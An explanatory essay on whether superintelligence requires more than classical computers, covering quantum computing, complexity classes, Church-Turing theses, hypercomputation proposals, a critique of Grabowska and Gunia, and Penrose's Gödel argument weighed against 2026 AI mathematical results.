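# Whether superintelligence needs more than conventional digital computers, and what quantum computers would add

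## The question, and how a quantum computer differs from a digital one

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people who write about such systems assume they would run on classical computers. A classical computer is any machine whose memory is always in one definite configuration of bits, each either 0 or 1. All of today's digital chips fit this definition, including those in phones and those that train AI models.

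A quantum computer instead stores and transforms quantum states, which quantum mechanics uses to describe things like atoms and electrons, and ends with a measurement. Physicists first proposed such machines in the early 1980s. For certain problems, such as breaking some widely used codes and simulating molecules, a large quantum computer would need far fewer steps than the best known classical methods. This raises the question of whether digital hardware limits machine intelligence, and whether a quantum computer would raise that limit.

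### Why most authors assume digital hardware

The concept of superintelligence doesn't require a digital machine. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, allowed for networked computers, cultured cortical tissue "or what have you", but his forecast concerns only digital hardware. He put the processing power of the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², and he asked how soon chips would close the gap if their speed kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months. He mentioned quantum computing once, in a note about the longer term, as something that "maybe" deserves consideration alongside molecular nanotechnology. He also set aside as implausible the idea that the brain depends on quantum effects.

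Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, overstate things when they write that Bostrom in 1998 linked superintelligence to growth in computing power driven by quantum technology, because the link rests on one hesitant note. They also cite his 2014 book for the idea that quantum computers might help create superintelligence, yet a few pages later they report that he expected superintelligence to be digital.

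The book gives reasons for that expectation in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links between processors carry signals at the speed of light. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Engineers can also edit a digital mind and copy it as often as the hardware allows, and the copies can share what they have learned. The passage doesn't list quantum computing among these advantages over biology, and the argument doesn't obviously need it, since ordinary chips already run about seven orders of magnitude faster than neurons.

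Classical memory is easier to copy than quantum memory. Quantum mechanics rules out any device that duplicates an arbitrary unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. If a system kept part of its working memory in quantum form, that part would lack some of the advantages Bostrom saw in software.

Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect the opposite, that advanced AI will use quantum computation. Maria Spiropulu is a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven founded and leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has a stake in the answer. One of their arguments is that if only one of two AI systems has a quantum computer that finds better solutions to hard optimisation problems, that system is more valuable. This could well be true without contradicting Bostrom's assumption, because it concerns what a superintelligence would gain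 from a quantum computer rather than what it would need. Bostrom defines superintelligence relative to human performance. People cannot find the prime factors of a 600-digit number, so failing at that task does not prevent an AI from meeting his definition.

### Three things "limit" could mean

Someone who says that digital computation limits superintelligence might mean that some task a superintelligence needs to do is uncomputable, would take too long to be feasible, or would cost too much. Each of these claims has to be judged on different evidence.

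If a task is uncomputable, no program solves it in every instance, however long the program runs. The standard example is the halting problem: given any program and its input, decide whether the program will ever stop. Should a superintelligence have to solve problems like that one, no digital machine would do. But a quantum computer would not do either. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, showed that the functions on whole numbers that it can compute are exactly the ones a Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936, with unlimited memory.)

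Other tasks are computable in principle but would take far too long. Trying every possible 100-bit key takes 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could search only keys about ten bits longer. When the work grows this quickly, faster hardware of the same kind helps little, and people need a better algorithm or a different kind of machine. Factoring is the best-known case where a quantum computer would help. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer.

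Cost is a softer barrier. Bostrom mentions a supercomputer that the US government had ordered for $94 million, which would perform 3 trillion operations per second, about a thirtieth of his lowest estimate for the brain. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion, well above that estimate. Computing had become cheaper without a change in the kind of computer. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, expect quantum computing to affect AI by providing extra computing power rather than new algorithms. If they are right, much of the argument should be about how much extra power it provides and what that power costs.

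Treating these claims as one leads to bad inferences. In their central argument, Grabowska and Gunia conclude that quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence, because quantum computers cannot perform hypercomputation (computing functions that no Turing machine can compute) and because physics caps the computing power of any machine. The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, since a machine that computes no new functions might still do in an hour what used to take a trillion years. They partly recognise this, and discuss accelerating existing AI algorithms as a separate route. They answer that no evidence shows those algorithms to be close to general intelligence, so running them faster would not produce it. That is a judgement more about the AI of 2024 than about quantum computers.

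### Feynman's simulator and Deutsch's computer

The idea of a quantum computer grew out of the difficulty of solving the basic equation of chemistry. Physicists have had this equation since the 1920s, and have known for nearly as long that it is too complicated to solve for more than a few electrons. Paul Dirac complained of this, as the physicist John Preskill recalled in his keynote *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025). Half a century after Dirac's complaint, Richard Feynman proposed using a quantum machine to solve quantum problems.

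Feynman did so in a 1981 lecture at a conference on the physics of computation at MIT, and the *International Journal of Theoretical Physics* printed the text the next year. Alsing, Cafaro and Mancini (2024), in *Feynman's “Simulating Physics with Computers”*, review it for a series on the journal's most influential articles. In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) asked what kind of machine could imitate nature exactly. His one rule was that the computer's size may grow only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates.

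A classical description breaks that rule almost immediately. If each of R particles can be at any of N points, the particles have Nᴿ possible arrangements, and a full description needs a separate number for each arrangement. With ten points, three particles have a thousand arrangements and twenty particles have 10²⁰.

Feynman considered two solutions. The first was to build the computer from quantum parts, which he said would make it "not a Turing machine, but a machine of a different kind". He guessed that a lattice of simple two-state elements could imitate any quantum system, though he was unsure whether this included the family of particles that electrons belong to. The second was to use a classical computer with randomness and require only that its results occur with the right frequencies.

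He concluded that random choices do not help a computer whose parts interact only with their neighbours. He rewrote the quantum equations to look as much as possible like ordinary probability theory, and some of the "probabilities" came out negative. In one example, four numbers describe a single two-state particle: 0.6, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to 1, and the pairs that correspond to real measurements add up to valid probabilities, such as 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. But no random process can produce a result with a probability of −0.1.

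Feynman had described a simulator, whose builder has to give it the laws of whatever system it imitates. David Deutsch wanted a computer whose laws of motion stay the same for every program, so that programming it only means preparing its memory. His 1985 model has a finite processor and an unlimited tape of two-state elements. It performs all the ordinary operations of a Turing machine plus eight further operations on single elements. Deutsch showed that these operations are enough to approximate, as closely as desired, any quantum transformation of any finite number of elements. Paul Benioff had already based a model of computation on quantum dynamics, but it showed no characteristically quantum property at the end of each step, and a Turing machine could reproduce it perfectly.

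### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

The two-state element is now called a qubit. Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, trapped ions, single neutral atoms and other systems, and the theory is the same for all of them. A qubit's state is a weighted combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1. The weights are complex numbers called amplitudes, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of the corresponding measurement outcome. A qubit with amplitudes 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 yields 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64.

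A qubit differs from a biased coin in that its amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and −0.8, measuring the qubit straight away gives the same odds as before, but the minus sign can change what happens if the qubit first goes through another operation.

The simplest illustration uses the Hadamard gate, a basic operation on one qubit. Physicists write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for the two definite states, and the gate acts on them as follows:

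H|0⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

H|1⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Applying the gate once to a qubit that starts at 0 makes both amplitudes 1/√2, so a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin. If the gate is applied a second time before measuring, two routes lead to each final outcome. The amplitude of a route is the product of the amplitudes of its steps. The table compares these amplitudes with the probabilities for a coin that starts on side 0 and gets two fair tosses.

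| Route | Amplitude with two Hadamard gates | Probability with two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0, then 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, then 1, then 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, then 0, then 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, then 1, then 1 | −½ | ¼ |

A second toss leaves the coin as random as the first did, because the probabilities of the routes to 0 add up to ½, and so do those of the routes to 1. The qubit gives 0 with certainty, because the amplitudes of its routes to 0 add up to 1 and those of its routes to 1 cancel.

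This adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and every quantum speed-up comes from it. Interference is easily destroyed. If someone measures the qubit between the two gates, the measurement leaves it in a definite state, and the second gate then makes both outcomes equally likely again. Unintended contact with the surroundings has the same effect as a measurement.

### Entanglement, and how much comes out

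Measuring two qubits has four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with its own amplitude. If 00 and 11 both have amplitude 1/√2 and the other two have amplitude 0, each qubit is equally likely to give 0 or 1, but the two results always match. The qubits are entangled, which means that describing each one separately can't fully describe their joint state.

Feynman's lecture argues that entanglement is more than the kind of agreement found between two sealed envelopes containing the same letter. An atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each meets a calcite crystal that sends it into one of two beams. If the crystals point the same way, the photons always take matching beams. If the crystals are at right angles, the photons always take opposite beams. Suppose the photons carried matching instructions, fixed in advance, for every crystal angle. If one crystal were then turned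 through a right angle in three steps of 30 degrees, the instruction would have to flip on at least one step. Crystals 30 degrees apart could therefore give matching results at most two-thirds of the time, averaged over the starting direction. Quantum mechanics predicts cos² 30°, or three-quarters, and Feynman reported that experiments agree with this prediction.

A classical computer can easily calculate that three-quarters, but it cannot reproduce the statistics with separate parts that each work from their own local record. The calculation gets harder as the number of qubits grows, because n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Storing them at ordinary precision would take about 18 million gigabytes, and each additional qubit doubles that figure.

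Describing the state of fifty qubits takes about a million billion amplitudes, but measuring the qubits gives only fifty bits and destroys the amplitudes. Under a theorem known as Holevo's bound, a recipient who shares no prior entanglement with the sender can get at most n bits from n qubits, however the message is encoded.

For the same reason, the popular claim that a quantum computer "tries all answers at once" is wrong. A lock with a 20-bit code has about a million possible codes. A quantum computer can run the checking program on an equal superposition of all of them, producing a state that pairs every code with its verdict. But measuring that state gives one code at random, almost certainly a wrong one. A classical computer that guesses once does just as well. Deutsch wrote in 1985 that although the state after such a run contains all the results, "at most one of these results is accessible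 in each universe". Even on his view that the separate computations really take place in parallel universes, an observer cannot read all their answers.

A user can sometimes learn a fact about many answers jointly. In Deutsch's example, a function f takes one bit and returns one bit, and the user wants to know whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. A classical computer needs two queries (calls of the function). Deutsch's program makes one query on a superposition of both inputs, then performs a measurement that fails half the time. When the measurement succeeds, it shows whether the two values are equal without revealing either of them. Because failed runs must be repeated, the program needs two queries on average, the same number as the classical computer. Later designs also put the output qubit into a superposition before the query, and these succeed every time.

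Useful quantum algorithms follow the same pattern on a larger scale. They exploit structure in the problem so that amplitudes for wrong answers cancel and amplitudes for right ones add up. A participant in the forum discussion of *if superpositions can suffer* described Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring, as working in the large space of amplitudes and then encoding its output to fit within Holevo's bound. The gain is much smaller when a problem has no such structure.

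### The complexity classes

Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. The usual dividing line is polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An exponential such as 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any such power. Five classes of yes-or-no problem matter for quantum computing.

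| Class | What it takes to solve the problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A classical computer, in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| BPP | A classical computer with random bits, in polynomial time, with a small chance of error | Do these two algebraic formulas define the same polynomial? |
| BQP | A quantum computer, in polynomial time, with a small chance of error | Does this number have a factor between 1 and k? |
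| NP | Perhaps a long search, but a classical computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Can three colours fill this map so that no neighbours match? |
| PSPACE | A classical computer with a polynomial amount of memory and as much time as it likes | Can the player to move force a win from this position in Hex, on a board of any size? |

Some of the relations between these classes have been proved. Everything in P is in BPP, because a computer can ignore its random bits. Everything in BPP is in BQP, because quantum gates can reproduce classical ones, and a Hadamard gate followed by a measurement produces random bits. Everything in BQP is in PSPACE, and the table of routes shows why. To find the probability of an outcome, a classical computer can go through the routes one at a time, adding each amplitude to a running total and reusing the same memory for the next. This can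 take a very long time, because there may be exponentially many routes, but it needs little memory. NP also contains P and lies inside PSPACE.

The rest is unproven, though often believed for good reasons. Most researchers think that P and BPP are the same class, so that random bits bring no fundamental gain. They also think that BQP is larger than BPP, with factoring as the main evidence, and that P is smaller than NP. They doubt that a quantum computer could solve the hardest problems in NP, such as map colouring, in polynomial time. Spiropulu and Neven describe similar relations between the classes and call them highly probable, but concede that the proofs are incomplete. For factoring, they point out that researchers have failed to find an efficient classical algorithm in about fifty years. A proof that BQP is larger than BPP would also show that P is smaller than PSPACE, which is a famously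 difficult question.

These classes are also a rough guide to what an intelligent system can do. They describe how the work grows with input size in the worst case, and they require an answer that is right, or very probably right, every time. People plan routes and design circuits without solving the worst cases, and a superintelligence could do the same to a much higher standard. But Spiropulu and Neven point out that for some optimisation problems, even a good approximation can take impractically long to find.

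## Whether a quantum computer can compute anything a digital one cannot

A quantum computer and a Turing machine compute the same functions, as Deutsch showed in a short proof. Popular accounts nevertheless often credit quantum computers with abilities that no digital computer could have. The World Economic Forum's *A computer scientist explains why AI has its limits* (2023), for example, describes quantum computing as "set to take computation beyond the algorithms of a Turing machine". This is true only of the individual steps, since a Turing machine cannot apply a Hadamard gate. People hoping to get around Deutsch's result have proposed several exotic machines.

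### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical versions

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact definition of what a person can calculate by rote. A "computer" was then a clerk who did calculations, and Turing's machine models an idealised clerk who follows fixed rules and has as much paper and time as the job needs. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function such a clerk can. Logicians accept it because several quite different definitions of rote calculation turned out to cover the same functions, and because nobody has found a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out that this evidence concerns what clerks can compute and does not rule out a physical device that could compute more.

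Claims about devices need their own theses. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) separates modest versions, which concern only computing machines, from bold ones, which concern all physical systems. The table's wording of both follows Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses*. The last row gives a stronger claim about speed.

| Thesis | Claim | Does quantum computing threaten it? |
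|---|---|---|
| Original (1936) | A Turing machine can compute every function that a person can compute by rote. | No |
| Modest physical | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. | No |
| Bold physical | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. | No, with a reservation about randomness |
| Extended | A classical computer with random bits can simulate any reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. | Yes |

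Deutsch's 1985 paper proposes a stricter version of the Church–Turing thesis, in which a single universal machine working by finite means can *perfectly* simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch noted that a Turing machine could not do this in a world of classical physics, because classical positions and speeds vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. He argued that a universal quantum computer can do it in the real world. But a Turing machine can still approximate these classical systems as closely as anyone likes, which is why later authors replaced "perfectly" with "to any specified accuracy".

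Deutsch also regarded the principle as a claim about physics. He wrote that people can build calculators because the laws of nature happen to permit physical models of addition and multiplication. He saw no contradiction in laws of nature that permitted a device that solves the halting problem. Whether our laws permit one is therefore an empirical question, and Copeland and Shagrir regard even the modest thesis as an open hypothesis.

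The extended thesis matters most for forecasts about AI. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's version, if some device computes a function in T steps, a Turing machine can compute it in Tᵏ steps for some fixed k. If k is 2, a job of a thousand steps would take a million, which is slower but still feasible. Yao concluded that, in principle, engineers who want more efficient computers need only improve the technology behind present designs. If he is right, digital hardware has no fundamental disadvantage.

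Shor's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer factor numbers in polynomial time, is the best-known reason to doubt that digital computers can efficiently simulate any physically reasonable machine. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, call it a potential counterexample but report that this is controversial, since some computer scientists doubt that a large quantum computer is a physically reasonable machine. A fast classical factoring algorithm might also exist, in which case Shor's algorithm would not be a counterexample.

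### Two ways to simulate a quantum computer

The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer is to store every amplitude and update the list after each gate. Two qubits that start at 00 have the amplitudes 1, 0, 0, 0 for the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. A Hadamard gate on the first qubit changes the list to 1/√2, 0, 1/√2, 0. If the next gate flips the second qubit whenever the first is 1, the simulator swaps the last two numbers and gets 1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2, which is the entangled pair described earlier. Every step is ordinary arithmetic that a person could do on paper.

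The trouble is the length of the list. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the list for fifty qubits takes up 18 million gigabytes, and the list for sixty takes up a thousand times as much. At 300 qubits, the list would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

The other method, used to prove that BQP is inside PSPACE, adds up the routes to an outcome one at a time. A laptop has enough memory to do this for thousands of qubits. The problem is now time, because each Hadamard gate doubles the number of routes. A program with 100 of these gates has about 10³⁰ routes, and a machine that followed a billion billion routes per second would need about 40,000 years to follow them all.

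Cleverer methods exploit regularities in particular programs, which makes some quantum programs easy to simulate, but no known method is fast for all of them. Speed doesn't affect what is computable, however, so either of the two methods above is enough to answer that question. A quantum computer counts as computing a yes-or-no function if it gives the right answer with a probability of at least two-thirds on every input. Without using any randomness, a Turing machine can calculate the probability of "yes" precisely enough to tell two-thirds from one-third, and then print the likelier answer, which is always correct. So the two machines compute the same functions and differ only in how much time and memory they need.

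The reservation about randomness is that a quantum computer can measure one fresh superposition after another and, if quantum randomness is genuine, produce an endless random string of bits. Church proved in 1940 that no Turing machine can generate such a string. Copeland holds that, if the string's length has no upper limit, a digital computer attached to a random source would refute even the modest thesis, but Shagrir denies that such a machine *computes* the string it emits. The dispute matters little for AI, because any classical computer can be connected to a random source. By the same argument about likelier answers, random bits also do not help a computer compute a definite function that was uncomputable before.

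### Proposals for computing the uncomputable

The argument from simulation assumes a machine with finitely many qubits, gates whose amplitudes a Turing machine can calculate, and time that runs forwards. Each proposal for quantum hypercomputation drops one of these assumptions.

**Infinitely precise amplitudes.** An amplitude can be any number of the right size, including one with infinitely many digits. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) describes a qubit in which the i-th decimal digit of an amplitude is 1 if the i-th Turing machine halts and 0 if it does not. An experimenter with unlimited copies of this qubit could solve the halting problem by measuring them to estimate the amplitude ever more closely and reading off its digits.

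The main objection is that no finite apparatus can prepare the qubit exactly, and an error of one part in ten billion makes every digit after about the tenth meaningless. Even with perfect copies of the qubit, each further decimal digit takes roughly a hundred times as many measurements to read, so reading more digits quickly becomes hopeless. The proposal also has little to do with quantum mechanics, since a bent coin whose chance of landing heads had the same digits would work equally well.

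Michael Nielsen found a related loophole in quantum theory, which permits any transformation that is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1. One such transformation takes a program's number and a bit, and flips the bit if the program halts. Applying it once would solve any given instance of the halting problem. Deutsch's result does not exclude this transformation, because that result covers only what a quantum computer can do with a finite processor and a fixed set of operations.

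Arrighi and Dowek asked what physical assumptions would prevent a quantum system from computing anything a digital computer cannot. Building on a theorem by the logician Robin Gandy, they assume that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and at all times, that information travels at a limited speed, and that any finite region has a finite number of distinguishable states. They also assume that all of space outside some finite region starts out blank, and they restrict amplitudes to a family of numbers that a computer can handle exactly. They prove that under these assumptions the evolution of the whole system is computable, so a hypercomputer would have to violate at least one of them. The restriction on amplitudes excludes a qubit whose amplitude encodes the halting problem, so the theorem doesn't show that no such qubit exists in nature.

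**Kieu's adiabatic algorithm.** Tien Kieu, a physicist at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, made the most detailed proposal. *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* (Kieu, 2003) claimed to give a procedure that decides, in finite time and with finite resources, whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. A classical computer can try one combination after another and will eventually find a solution if there is one, but it will search for ever if there is none. Mathematicians have proved that no Turing machine can decide all such cases, by showing that the problem is equivalent to the halting problem.

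Kieu proposed letting a physical system do the infinite search. He gave each combination of whole numbers an energy equal to the square of the amount by which it fails to solve the equation. The lowest possible energy of a system with these energies is zero exactly when a solution exists. To find the lowest-energy state, the experimenter starts with a simpler system in its own lowest-energy state and slowly changes the conditions until the system has the energies Kieu assigned. By the adiabatic theorem, the system stays in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough.

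How slowly the process must run depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next one, which can be extremely small. If a program could calculate a safe running time for every equation, a Turing machine could simulate the process accurately enough to solve an undecidable problem. So no such program exists, and the experimenter needs another way to know that the run was long enough. Kieu proposed a test based on measurement, claiming that any state that turns up more than half the time must be the lowest. He proved this for systems with two states and argued that it extends to infinitely many. That extension is the weak point, because with more than two states, a wrong one might have most of the probability. Kieu's *Reply to Andrew Hodges*, which answers a criticism by Hodges, also lists a paper by another critic that offers three counterexamples to the plan.

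Kieu rejected the objections, and in *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* he attributed them partly to "entrenched but baseless prejudice". We would learn little about quantum computers from his proposal even if it worked. Kieu explains in *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes* that it goes outside the standard model of quantum computation, gives answers that are correct only with some probability, and needs a system with infinitely many states. The quantum computers that companies are building out of qubits have finitely many.

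Some solutions to Einstein's equations of gravity contain **closed timelike curves**, which are paths that lead back to their own past. A computer with access to one could receive data from its own future. To avoid paradoxes, Deutsch proposed that whatever enters the loop must match what comes out of it. A programmer could then arrange the computation so that the only consistent history contains the answer to a hard problem. Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2009 that if the loop can carry only a polynomial amount of data, such a computer can efficiently solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. These problems are all computable, so the loop would provide an enormous speed-up rather than hypercomputation. Aaronson and two colleagues later showed that with no limit on the size of the loop, the computer could also solve the halting problem. Both results hold equally for classical and quantum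 computers. Nobody has any evidence that nature contains usable time loops.

The hypercomputer that Copeland and Shagrir find hardest to dismiss doesn't need a quantum computer either, because its extra power would come from a black hole. István Németi and his colleagues imagine an ordinary digital computer that stays on Earth and runs a program for ever, while an observer flies into a huge, slowly rotating black hole. Gravity slows the observer's clock, so the computer's endless future fits into a finite stretch of the observer's time. The computer sends a signal if the program halts, so an observer who has received nothing by a certain moment knows that the program never halts. Critics reply that gravity would compress the signal until it was energetic enough to destroy the receiver, and that an endless computation needs endless memory and energy. Németi's group has offered answers to both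 objections.

### Grabowska and Gunia's argument

Grabowska and Gunia, whose conclusion came up earlier, rely on the failure of such proposals to argue that quantum computers will not help to create superintelligence. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The creation of superintelligence depends on increases in computing power.
2. The computing power of classical machines is limited.
3. Quantum computers might help create superintelligence if they could get past those limits.
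4. Physics limits the computing power of every machine, and no machine, quantum or classical, can perform hypercomputation.
5. Therefore quantum computers cannot contribute to superintelligence.

Premise 4 is plausible, though Copeland and Shagrir would call it unproven. But the argument uses "computing power" in two senses. The writers Grabowska and Gunia cite for the first premise, such as Ray Kurzweil, meant more transistors and more operations per second. In the discussion of hypercomputation, the term means the range of functions a machine can compute at all. A machine can have many more transistors and run much faster without being able to compute any new functions.

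Digital hardware has gained speed and memory, but today's data centres compute no function that a 1950s computer could not have computed with enough memory and time. If a machine had to perform hypercomputation to contribute to AI, faster chips could not have contributed, and the first premise would be false. The physical limits in premise 4 don't make the argument valid, because two machines can be subject to the same ultimate limit and still differ enormously in speed.

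Grabowska and Gunia could reply that superintelligence requires hypercomputation, since they write that a quantum route to the technological singularity (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) "seems to require" overcoming both uncomputability and exponential running times. But they support this claim with two references rather than an argument, and it is hard to see what the argument would be. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligent machine must outperform people, and nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem.

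Their argument about speed is stronger than their argument about computability. They point out that exponential quantum speed-ups are known only for special problems, and that experts doubt quantum computers can efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP. This is a good reason to expect a limited contribution from quantum computers, but it does not support the claim that quantum computers can contribute nothing.

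The paper also contains errors that exaggerate the barrier. Grabowska and Gunia write that before Shor's algorithm of 1994, no machine could factor numbers in finite time. But trial division can factor any whole number given enough time. For example, trying 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn is enough to factor 91. They later say that BQP and NP do not overlap, but both classes contain everything in P, as well as the yes-or-no version of factoring.

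Their history of quantum hypercomputation also contains errors. They trace it to a 1946 paper by Arthur Komar, but that paper appeared in 1964 and concerns whether there is a general procedure for telling if two physical states can interfere, not what quantum computers can do. They list Deutsch's 1985 paper among proposals for hypercomputation, although Deutsch states in the abstract that his machine cannot compute any function a Turing machine can't. They also take "quantum supremacy" to mean computing what no Turing machine can, and conclude that it looks infeasible. Preskill coined the term for a quantum device performing some task beyond the practical reach of digital computers. Google's researchers reported doing this in 2019, five years before the paper came out.

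### What this means for artificial minds

If a mind works by a computable process, either kind of machine can run it. A quantum computer can execute any classical program, including today's language models, though there would be no obvious reason to use it for that. Given enough time, a digital computer can reproduce the answers of an AI that runs on quantum hardware, but it might be too slow to be useful. An AI that relied on long quantum computations might answer within a minute on the hardware designed for it, while its digital copy would need longer than the age of the universe.

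A superintelligence on quantum hardware would also face the same limits as one on digital hardware. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A superintelligence on quantum hardware would therefore have no infallible general method for checking other software, including other AIs, though it could still check many particular programs, as human engineers do. Physics contains similar problems. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can tell, for every idealised quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. The materials in their proof are highly artificial, and physicists often answer the question for real ones.

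The Church-Turing thesis does not settle whether the human mind is a computable process. The philosopher John Searle wrote that the thesis trivially implies that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church and Turing's arguments are about rote calculation and do not support a claim about brains. Searle's conclusion needs something like the bold physical thesis, which is a hypothesis about nature. Most brain scientists assume that hypothesis, but the physicist Roger Penrose rejects it because he thinks human mathematical insight is uncomputable.

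## Whether intelligence or consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain

Penrose and others think that digital computers lack something brains have. People who believe this may mean that human thinking is uncomputable, that the brain uses quantum effects to compute faster than any classical machine could, or that conscious experience needs quantum effects. Either of the first two claims, if true, might limit what a digital system can do. The claim about consciousness would not, because a system could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence even if it experienced nothing.

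### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for uncomputable thought rests on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a program can list everything they prove. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F, which amounts to proving G false. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

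The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this sets minds apart from machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose a program captures everything a human mathematician can recognise as true in arithmetic. Then some formal system F proves exactly those statements.
2. If F is consistent, its Gödel statement G is true and F does not prove it.
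3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
4. So the mathematician can recognise that G is true.
5. By step 1, F must then prove G, which contradicts step 2.
6. Therefore no program captures the mathematician's ability.

The standard objection is to step 3. Hilary Putnam raised it in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Anyone can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If her reasoning is equivalent to F, she can't prove it either. She may feel sure that her reasoning is consistent, but mathematicians have been wrong about this before. Gottlob Frege took the axioms on which he built arithmetic to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 showing that they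 led to a contradiction. A program equivalent to a human mathematician would also be enormous, so she could hardly check its consistency by reading it.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct individual mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. He concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth". A sound algorithm yields only truths. Mathematicians might be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose finds both options implausible, but Gödel's theorem excludes neither. Penrose also offered another version of the argument, which assumes that we know our own reasoning to be sound. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. Gödel's own conclusion was weaker than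 Penrose's. He held that either the mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human could settle.

### Mathematical research by digital computers

Penrose meant his conclusion to apply to mathematical understanding in general, so what computers have achieved in research mathematics is relevant to it. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with its AI model Claude as the author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem, which had been open for decades, is whether every transformation in a large class (the bounded linear operators) of an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras,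 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

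These results do not strictly refute Penrose's Gödel argument, which is about recognising truths that a given system cannot prove. A formal proof shows that a statement follows from accepted axioms, and Penrose never denied that a program listing every consequence of the axioms would eventually reach each such proof. But listing consequences is far too slow, so the models must have had some way to pick out ideas worth pursuing. That ability is a large part of what people usually mean by mathematical insight, and the models had it while running on classical chips.

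The models learned definitions and techniques from the human mathematics in their training data, so a defender of Penrose could reply that they borrowed their insight from it too. But they could not have copied the counterexample, because nobody had found one. The reply is stronger for the choice of axioms and concepts, since in these cases people had already posed the questions and accepted the axioms.

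The sign error is also relevant because Gödel's theorem limits consistent formal systems, and a program that sometimes asserts falsehoods and later corrects them does not have to be one. Alan Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Like a mathematician, a fallible program can judge that a system is probably consistent and accept its Gödel statement on that basis. The results of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that research mathematics needs no uncomputable process. People might still have an uncomputable ability that such research doesn't require, but it would then be unclear what a superintelligence would lose by lacking it.

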